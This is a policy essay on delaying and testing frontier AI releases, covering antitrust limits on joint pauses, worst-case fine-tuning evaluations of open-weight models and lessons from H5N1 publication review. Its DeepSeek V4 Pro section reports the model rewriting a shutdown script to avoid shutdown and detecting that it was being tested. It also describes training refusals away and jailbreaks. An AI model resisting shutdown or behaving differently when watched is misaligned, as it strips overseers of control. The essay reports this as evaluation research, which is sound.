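Research on deadlines comes mostly from psychology laboratories and accident investigations. In an experiment on sunk costs, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an aviation company that had spent 90% of its budget on a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. 85% said they would spend the rest to finish the plane. In another group, which was asked about spending the same sum with no earlier investment, 17% said they would. A developer that has trained a model, booked a launch and promised the weights may be similarly reluctant to stop. But the experiment used an imaginary budget and had no announced date, so it cannot show how strong that reluctance is.

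Time pressure can also make people rely too much on what they learn first. Kruglanski and Freund (1983) found that participants who had to hurry gave more weight to early information and to stereotypes, but the effect was weaker when they expected to have to explain their judgements. If the same is true of release decisions, a hurried developer could give a reassuring early test more weight than a worrying late one, and having to justify the decision to someone outside the launch team might reduce this bias.

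The best-known case of overruled dissent is the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers, who had the power to overrule the engineers, reversed it. Seven people died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued that schedule pressure was only part of the explanation, because years of flying with damaged seals had made the danger look normal. Challenger is also only one case, and it is famous because it ended badly.

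A little direct evidence from AI testing suggests that haste makes tests less thorough. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, but the company changed this to six months in 2024 because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late and that the extra time helped testers draw out more of the model's abilities. The company was explaining why it had relaxed its own rule, but the explanation is plausible because a rushed test can miss an ability that a misuser with more time would find.

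These findings favour announcing a decision date rather than a release date. Anthropic did roughly this in November, when Amodei said he could extend the six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An extension would then be part of the plan and would not look like a broken promise.

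Companies can also make it safer to object. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and bars agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These rules protect staff who speak up, but they do not give anyone outside management the power to stop a launch.

### Could developers lawfully agree to wait?

If waiting alone achieves little, developers could agree to wait together, but US competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms (the "rule of reason"). But they treat some, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully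 Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could be illegal per se because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs tests and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement between the developers carries the most risk. Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

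Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. The US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic and fell mostly on outsiders, but a company could find out only by risking years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

A common two-week wait before publishing weights, though much narrower than a pause in development, would still be an agreement about when competing products reach the market. Developers would face less antitrust risk if they shared test findings and then each made its own decision, but even this may worry their lawyers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, writes that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter joint testing and information sharing.

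A lawsuit is now testing whether AI companies can legally agree to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to do so, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' products filed a class action alleging an illegal agreement, though they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a government waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as signs that the companies knew the legal risk.

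AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", Law360 reported. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion has some basis, since an agreement to delay dangerous models could also protect the largest companies from cheaper rivals. As a middle course, the competition agencies could explain which kinds of cooperation they would accept. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in such guidance. Guidance would not remove the legal risk entirely, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

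Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at a defined threshold, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. The same reasoning would cover a compulsory waiting period. But an American law or waiver would not determine what Moonshot and Z.ai do in China. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw that when each developer follows its own country's law, the unilateralist's curse applies to countries instead of developers, and the country with the most optimistic view of the risk decides for everyone.

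## What can tests before release show, and how long do they need?

A company that sells hosted access can test its whole service, including the filters around the model and the staff who watch for abuse. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Tests before an open-weight release therefore have to cover the model on its own, altered versions that misusers could plausibly make, and the model with better tools that people may later attach to it.

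Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. For example, the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) from the American company Thinking Machines Lab reports that its open-weight model, Inkling, scored 78% on FORTRESS, a test of how models handle hostile prompts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36%. The difference matters if people use the models as published, but very little once someone has trained the refusals away, as a determined attacker would. Researchers got past the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they modified, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

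The plausible alterations to a model depend on who is making them. An amateur may do no more than download an uncensored copy, while a well-funded group can spend months on fine-tuning. Zhang therefore asks developers to describe, before testing, the technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time of the misuser they have in mind. Without that description, outsiders can't tell what a passed test rules out.

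Future tools are harder to account for. A model's score depends partly on the software around it, such as a web browser or a program that divides a long task into steps. People will keep improving that software after the weights are public, so a developer should treat today's score as a minimum.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did this to test whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also asked whether gpt-oss would extend what people could already do with other open models.

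The testers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it on material from each field, with access to a web browser and, for hacking, a computer terminal.

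The comparison models were three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's evaluations and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and roughly three to five points better than R1 with a browser.

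The hacking training made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on every hacking evaluation, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

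OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be dangerous with the Chinese models as published. That would overstate the added risk, which is a safer error than understating it. Other weaknesses could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

Many of the model's failures on the hacking challenges also had little to do with hacking skill. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, and better software around it might partly correct these problems. The researchers also estimated that the model would solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching public code for flaws on their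 own computer.

According to its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI first compared the model mainly with R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out during testing. These newer models were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. A month earlier, publishing gpt-oss would have looked more like an advance. Developers should therefore date their findings about marginal risk and check them again just before release.

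### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. It did not ask them to repeat the work, because few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment and expertise to do so, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. It added training material on faulty laboratory procedures, wrote a new test whose answers were not available online and updated an old virology test. It also reported more clearly whether the model had failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability. These were substantial improvements, since a dangerous model can pass a test that counts refusals as inability.

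METR (2025) deliberately limited its review to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider what might happen if someone with greater resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and published the result for others to build on.

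METR asked OpenAI what results would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close gpt-oss came to them or whether they were sensible. METR's account of the review also needed OpenAI's approval. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but did not change its conclusions.

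### Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling in July 2026 after testing a wider range of harms. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and general misuse, along with tests using harmful text, image and audio prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access: Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage.

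The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate Inkling's worst-case abilities, and tested versions with their refusals suppressed. It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate of marginal risk relied only on test scores and left out such factors.

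Thinking Machines Lab found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play. The lab advises developers to put filters around the model. Filters help a company building a chatbot, but they do not restrain someone who wants to misuse the model.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly justifies publishing a programming model on the grounds that it posed no frontier risk beyond what already existed.

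Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows the effect of a provider's safeguards more clearly. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or block the findings. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results.

Concordia tested the August 2026 version of V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. When tests gave the model a chance to avoid shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia's jailbreak attacks, which adapted to the model's responses, lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

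The shutdown figures may not hold outside the test, because the model often detected that it was being tested. Concordia AI also worked through an API, without access to the weights, so its results do not show what fine-tuning could add. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models, and that V4 Pro could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The same weak safeguards could be much more serious in a stronger model.

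Concordia published its results in November, too late to influence the August version's release. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had outside firms test its Hy4 model before release that month. In December DeepSeek adopted a policy that requires separate approvals for hosted access and open weights. Before publishing weights, it will now retest a model without the hosted service's guardrails, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

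### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do so. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have missed the right approach. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

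A release decision also depends on how often a dangerous model would pass the tests, which a capability score does not measure. In the earlier example, the test caught 70% of dangerous models, but real developers have few past cases from which to estimate that rate. They could give testers several models with hidden abilities and count how many of those abilities the testers find. This would at least identify a poor testing team, though a good result would apply only to abilities like the ones hidden.

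### Can a developer remove the danger before release?

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering the training data, for example by removing documents about biological weapons before training begins. An attacker who fine-tunes the finished model then has to teach it the missing knowledge, which is harder than undoing training that taught a model to refuse.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that filtering training data withstands later fine-tuning. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. In the independent tests that Casper and colleagues describe, the best safeguards lasted several hundred steps.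 But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or connected a search tool.

OpenAI had less success with a weaker method. It filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction in biology data. With refusals trained away, the two models did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

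Both findings can be right. Half the biology documents may still contain most important facts many times over, while near-complete removal leaves a model much less to learn from. Size could matter too, because a larger model may be able to work out some of what is missing, though Thinking Machines Lab regards this as an open question. Web search is a more immediate problem, because a browser can supply facts that filtering has removed. Most of the biology improvement in OpenAI's altered model came from removing refusals and using a browser.

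Filtering is probably less suited to limiting hacking skills, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot's filtering of the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

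According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so any hacking knowledge already in the base may have survived. The 81% figure also applies only to the model as Moonshot published it, and someone who wants to misuse it could fine-tune it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. A worst-case fine-tuning test would show how long the reduction lasts.

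Filtering has to happen before or during training, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in the last week before release would have to repeat some of the training. That could take much longer than the testing did.

### How long testing takes

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months previously. Some testers were to have less than a week with o3. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process.

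The following times measure different things, but they give some idea of the range.

| Model | Testing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Safety tests before launch | About 6 months |
| o3 | Safety tests by some staff and outside groups | Less than a week |
| gpt-oss | Changes that outside reviewers could recommend | Up to 14 business days of work |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's tests for critical hacking ability | Several days for a warning, less than 4 weeks more to confirm it |
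| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Concordia AI's evaluation of the August version | Results about 15 weeks after the version's date |

Different kinds of test take different amounts of time, which helps reconcile the o3 and GPT-4 figures. Automated questions can run overnight, and a company can reuse questions from earlier models. Experts need longer to explore what a new model can do. A trial that compares novices working with and without the model may take months, because the organisers have to recruit people and give them time to attempt the task. A developer that allows only a week for testing is therefore choosing to leave out some kinds of test.

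Outside evaluators have said that short access affects their results. METR wrote in 2025 that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably draw out better performance. Its review of gpt-oss excluded any improvement that would take OpenAI more than 14 business days, however useful.

Testers need suitable access as well as time. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some outside groups versions with fewer safeguards. Testers without such versions may spend much of a short window getting past refusals. OpenAI also let several groups read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. METR wants developers to set concrete risk thresholds before testing and share them with the public or outside reviewers. This takes no time from the test period and prevents a developer from deciding what counts as dangerous after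 seeing the score.

A developer can do much of the preparation before the model is finished. OpenAI first tried its worst-case fine-tuning on o4-mini and showed the reviewers the results so they could criticise the method early. It then tested a nearly final version of gpt-oss. Late training can change a model, so the developer still has to repeat the most important tests on the exact weights it intends to publish.

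### When should testing stop?

More testing will nearly always teach a developer something, so "test until we are sure" gives no stopping point. A more useful rule is to continue as long as another week is expected to prevent more harm than the delay costs. In symbols, the developer runs another week if

p × H × d > (1 − p) × (1 − f) × c

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and d is the increase in the share of dangerous models caught. On the right-hand side, f is the share of safe models that the test wrongly flags, and c is the value a safe release loses in a week. That side includes only safe models that pass, because a developer that withholds a model loses nothing more by deciding a week later.

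In the earlier example, the probability of danger was 0.15 and the harm 400, so raising detection by one percentage point prevents 0.15 × 400 × 0.01 = 0.6 of expected harm. Suppose each week of delay reduces the value of a safe release by 1. If the tests wrongly flag 10% of safe models, each week of delay reduces expected value by 0.85 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.765.

The developer should run another week of tests only if it raises detection by more than about 1.3 points. Each week loses about 0.77, so a week that raises detection by five points is worth running because it gains 3, but one that raises it by one point gains only 0.6.

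The result depends heavily on how fast the model loses value. If a safe release lost all its value evenly over five months, each week of delay would reduce that value by about 4.6, for an expected loss of about 3.5. Even the week of testing that raised detection by five percentage points would not be worth running. The first test, which raises detection from zero to 70%, would still be worth several weeks of delay. A company that applies the same rule but counts only its own lost sales, and not harm to other people, will stop testing too early.

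The developer should recalculate whenever it learns something new. If a worrying result raised the probability of danger from 0.15 to 0.30, a week of testing that improved detection by one percentage point would prevent 1.2 of expected harm and lose 0.63 of expected benefit through delay. That week would now be worthwhile, though it was not before. More testing may also clear safe models that an earlier test wrongly flagged, a benefit the rule above leaves out. At the original 0.15 probability of danger, with a safe release still worth 90, each percentage-point reduction in false alarms would add 0.77 to the week's value.

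Deciding week by week whether to keep testing can mislead a developer if a test produces nothing until it is complete. Suppose a fine-tuning study takes three weeks and then raises detection by ten points. The first week alone has no benefit, but the whole study has a benefit of 6 and a loss of about 2.3. The developer should compare the benefit and loss for each complete test, and apply the weekly rule only to work that produces results steadily.

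After the test that catches 70% of dangerous models, the expected harm from those that pass is 18. Even a perfect further test could prevent at most 18, so at 0.77 a week it would be worth running only if it took less than about 23 weeks.

It is hardest to estimate how much another week of testing will improve detection. Developers could record when testers found each serious problem in earlier models. If most problems appeared in the first ten days, developers would need a specific reason to test for a fourth week, such as an unfinished fine-tuning study. The record would be less useful for a new kind of ability, and serious findings can come late, as they did in the GPT-4 tester's account.

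### Fixed periods or named tests?

A fixed test period is easy to plan around and easy for outsiders to check. It also protects testers from a manager who wants to cut their time in the final week. But it ends on the same day whether or not the tests are finished. Thirty days would have been long enough for OpenAI to confirm Astra's hacking ability, but not to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities, which reportedly took two months. If a simple model passes every test in a week, the remaining three weeks delay its release without teaching testers anything more.

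The alternative is to end the period when the developer has completed a named set of tests. For open weights, the tests would include ones without the provider's safeguards, worst-case fine-tuning, and a fresh comparison with the models available at the time. This is closer to the stopping rule because the length of the period depends on what the developer still needs to learn. It also gives the developer a reason to prepare early, since finishing sooner means an earlier release.

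A developer can shorten the testing period by choosing easy tests or doing them badly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how companies should release advanced models openly, so each company would largely be choosing its own tests. Outside reviewers could reduce this problem by agreeing on the tests and thresholds beforehand and confirming that the developer has completed the tests. Testing could also go on indefinitely, because someone can always suggest another test.

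A developer can set a review date and name the tests it wants finished by then. If the tests finish early, it can decide early. If they are unfinished on the review date, it has to explain what another week is likely to reveal and why that is worth the delay. An unfinished fine-tuning study or an unexplained warning would be a good reason to extend, but a general wish for more testing would not.

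## What did biosecurity learn from reviewing research before publication?

A published laboratory method is as hard to take back as published model weights, and biologists have more experience deciding whether to publish such methods. The US government calls the most worrying work dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. In the best-known disputes, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. The board could recommend that a journal change or withhold a paper, but it could not legally force the journal to comply.

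### Two papers in 2005

In May 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish two Stanford researchers' study of how terrorists might poison the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) objected, and the journal postponed the paper, which was due on 25 May. It appeared on 28 June (McCook, *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*). The journal made no substantive changes, according to Check (2005) in *Bioterror paper gets online*.

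HHS had called the study a "road map for terrorists", but the study also showed the dairy industry where it was vulnerable. An opinion article carried by Stanford REAP, a research programme at the authors' university, argued that information about microbiology was already widely available, so the best defence was to keep a country's scientists better informed. The five-week delay gave officials time to make their case, but no information useful to an attacker was removed.

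Later that year, scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that killed millions of people in 1918. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, consulted the heads of three federal health bodies, who all thought the benefits of publishing far outweighed the risks. At the last minute, the HHS secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the NSABB also review the work. The board unanimously endorsed publication, according to *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Kennedy maintained that he could and would have published whatever the board decided, because federal policy left research open unless it was classified.

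Board member Paul Keim later regretted the decision because a different one would have affected policy. He told Scientific American in *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that he wished the board had had more time.

### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. In 2011 two research teams independently produced forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu spreads among humans. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

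The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects but did not know that the results raised security concerns until the teams submitted their papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and alerted HHS, which asked the NSABB to review them. The board did so that autumn, and on 20 December it announced its recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to Resnik (2024) in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Neither journal had to comply, but both delayed publication.

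In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, to allow time for public discussion. The pause, which eventually lasted a year, applied to new experiments and did not settle what would happen to the two finished papers.

The WHO convened 22 experts in Geneva that February, and they favored publishing the research in full after a laboratory safety review and a campaign to explain the work to the public. The group included both lead researchers and representatives of both journals, so it was hardly neutral. Fouchier himself described it as "a group of experts on influenza research" and said the wider scientific community should have a say, according to the AFP report *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012).

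When the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, it had revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus's spread and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments on both sides.

The majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that withholding the results would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data would be immediately useful to someone planning harm. They doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread, so the promised benefit would probably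 not come soon.

The two sides even disagreed about whether the altered viruses were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority thought they did not appear to be, while the dissenters thought Fouchier's were. According to Richards, in *Flu Review Criticized*, board member Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, sent NIH a letter criticising how it had run the second review.

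Fouchier then needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which treated sending his manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology. He said in April that he would submit it to *Science* without one, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison, and eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence before the end of April.

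Erasmus challenged the requirement in court and lost in September 2013. An appeal court annulled that judgment in mid-2015 because the lower court had not been entitled to rule, according to slides published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). The appeal therefore left open whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about eight months after the NSABB began its first review.

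### Why vetted readers could not have the details

When the NSABB first advised withholding the details, it also urged the government to find a secure way to share them with scientists and health officials who needed them. Officials said in December 2011 that they would try. By March they had told the board that this was impossible, according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012).

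Export law was a large part of the problem. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only while scientists share it openly. If they agree to limit who can read it, for whatever reason, they lose the exemption. Fouchier and Kawaoka had reluctantly accepted limited distribution, which brought their work under American and Dutch controls. Even the NSABB's second meeting needed special licences so that foreign experts could read the revised papers, which they received on paper and had to hand back.

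American law also treats giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A university laboratory might therefore have needed licences to share such information with its own foreign researchers.

International agreements also made it difficult to restrict the results. Countries provide flu samples to the WHO's network in return for a share of the benefits from research on them. The Congressional Research Service warned that some countries might see restricted results as a breach of that bargain and share fewer samples. The virus had infected people in at least 15 countries, so a useful list of approved readers would have had to include many laboratories and health ministries, which would have made the results harder to keep secure.

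When the papers arrived, nobody had built a system for choosing those readers or protecting the information. *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (The Poultry Site, 2012) reported that the meeting recognised how difficult it would be to create one quickly. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the NSABB, said officials told the board they could not share the details with only some people. The board then had to choose between full publication and none, so its change of mind is not good evidence that it would have preferred full publication to a working system of restricted access. Both the majority and the dissenters said such a system was badly needed.

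Withholding a detail was easier when the researcher wanted to do it. In 2013 scientists in California reported what they believed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing treatments could not neutralise. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that their leader, Stephen Arnon, asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the editors agreed. *Nature*, by contrast, decided after the H5N1 dispute that it would no longer consider removing key details from papers or limiting access to selected readers.

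### The rules that followed

The NSABB proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research in 2007 but was still waiting for an official response when the H5N1 papers arrived, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The government issued its first general policy on such research in the same week as the board's second vote. The table lists the main American measures since then. The entries up to 2024 draw on *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

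| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use research policy | Funding agencies review work on 15 listed agents and toxins for seven kinds of risky result |
| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | HHS must approve certain H5N1 experiments before NIH can fund them |
| September 2014 | Institutional policy | Universities and other institutions must help oversee dual-use research |
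| October 2014 | Funding pause | Agencies stop funding work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | HHS review framework | HHS ends its pause and reviews proposals that could create more dangerous pandemic pathogens |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One policy replaces the separate rules, with effect from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Agencies suspend risky projects while the government writes a stricter policy |
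| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Federal funding ends for seven kinds of experiment, and an independent body reviews borderline proposals |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at leading government laboratories, including the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox virus. The government promised to lift the pause once a new policy was ready but set no date, and for HHS it lasted more than three years. The scientists' own moratorium had also run well past its original 60 days.

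The 2017 framework covered very little research in practice. By Epstein's count, HHS reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, however, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create pathogens the framework covered. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Unless these errors explain the gap, most of the relevant research was escaping review.

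Until 2024, the rules for pandemic pathogens also allowed researchers to create a new pathogen only if it could plausibly cause a pandemic without the experiment. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because creating a virus that would otherwise never threaten anyone adds a danger and does little to prepare for pandemics that could happen anyway. The 2024 policy dropped this condition for no obvious reason.

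On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy. It will no longer fund experiments that make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other effects, if these could have serious consequences for society. It also will not fund the reconstruction of extinct agents, which would rule out funding a repeat of the 1918 work. If a proposal might have one of these results, a single independent body reviews it before an agency decides on funding. The review should take no more than 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

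The policy contains much less about publication. Researchers may have to warn publishers before submitting a paper, but journals need only "consider" stricter review. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, such as developing biological AI models, unless a foreign country or organisation on a US list of concern is involved, so it would not normally stop an American developer from publishing such a model's weights. Instead, a group of officials will monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

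In late 2026 the government was still putting the new system in place. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the new review process exist. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the suspensions affect 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

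### Review at publication comes too late

When the NSABB received the H5N1 papers, both teams had already made the viruses and Fouchier had announced his results at a conference in Malta. The board could influence only who learned the details. It concluded that researchers and funders should identify such problems well before a manuscript was ready. Ehrlich (2014) made the same criticism in *H5N1*. NIH could have raised concerns when it read the proposals, because the experiments clearly belonged to categories that experts had singled out in 2004 and 2007.

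Early review need not burden most researchers. Under the 2012 policy, NIH reviewed 785 projects involving the listed agents and toxins and classed ten as dual-use research of concern. It then agreed on precautions with each team.

An AI developer also makes important choices long before release, such as what to leave out of the training data and whether to publicly promise to release the weights. A reviewer who first sees the model in launch week can still advise against publishing the weights, but can no longer influence those earlier choices.

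Early review cannot replace later checks, because experiments and training runs can both produce surprises. Z.ai, for example, found that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than the company had planned. The 2026 biosecurity policy requires researchers to stop immediately if their work unexpectedly becomes a prohibited kind, and to notify their funding agency within 24 hours. A developer could similarly plan to repeat its review whenever a model is more capable than expected.

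Early review also depends on people admitting that their work needs it. The 2017 framework may have missed many projects because researchers and funders did not think its definition applied. Under the 2026 policy, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not risky. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

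The reviewer's independence matters too. NIH funded the H5N1 studies and oversaw the board that reviewed them. Ehrlich proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, and a limited role for any agency that had funded the research under discussion. An AI company that judges its own model has a stronger conflict of interest, because it also expects to profit from the release.

Secrecy made the H5N1 review harder to trust. Board members could not correct mistaken press reports without revealing confidential material, and Ehrlich writes that leaks and misunderstandings damaged the board's credibility. Some secrecy was unavoidable. After the March meeting, though, the board published its votes and both sides' reasons without the sensitive details, and AI reviewers could do the same.

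### The scientists' case against review

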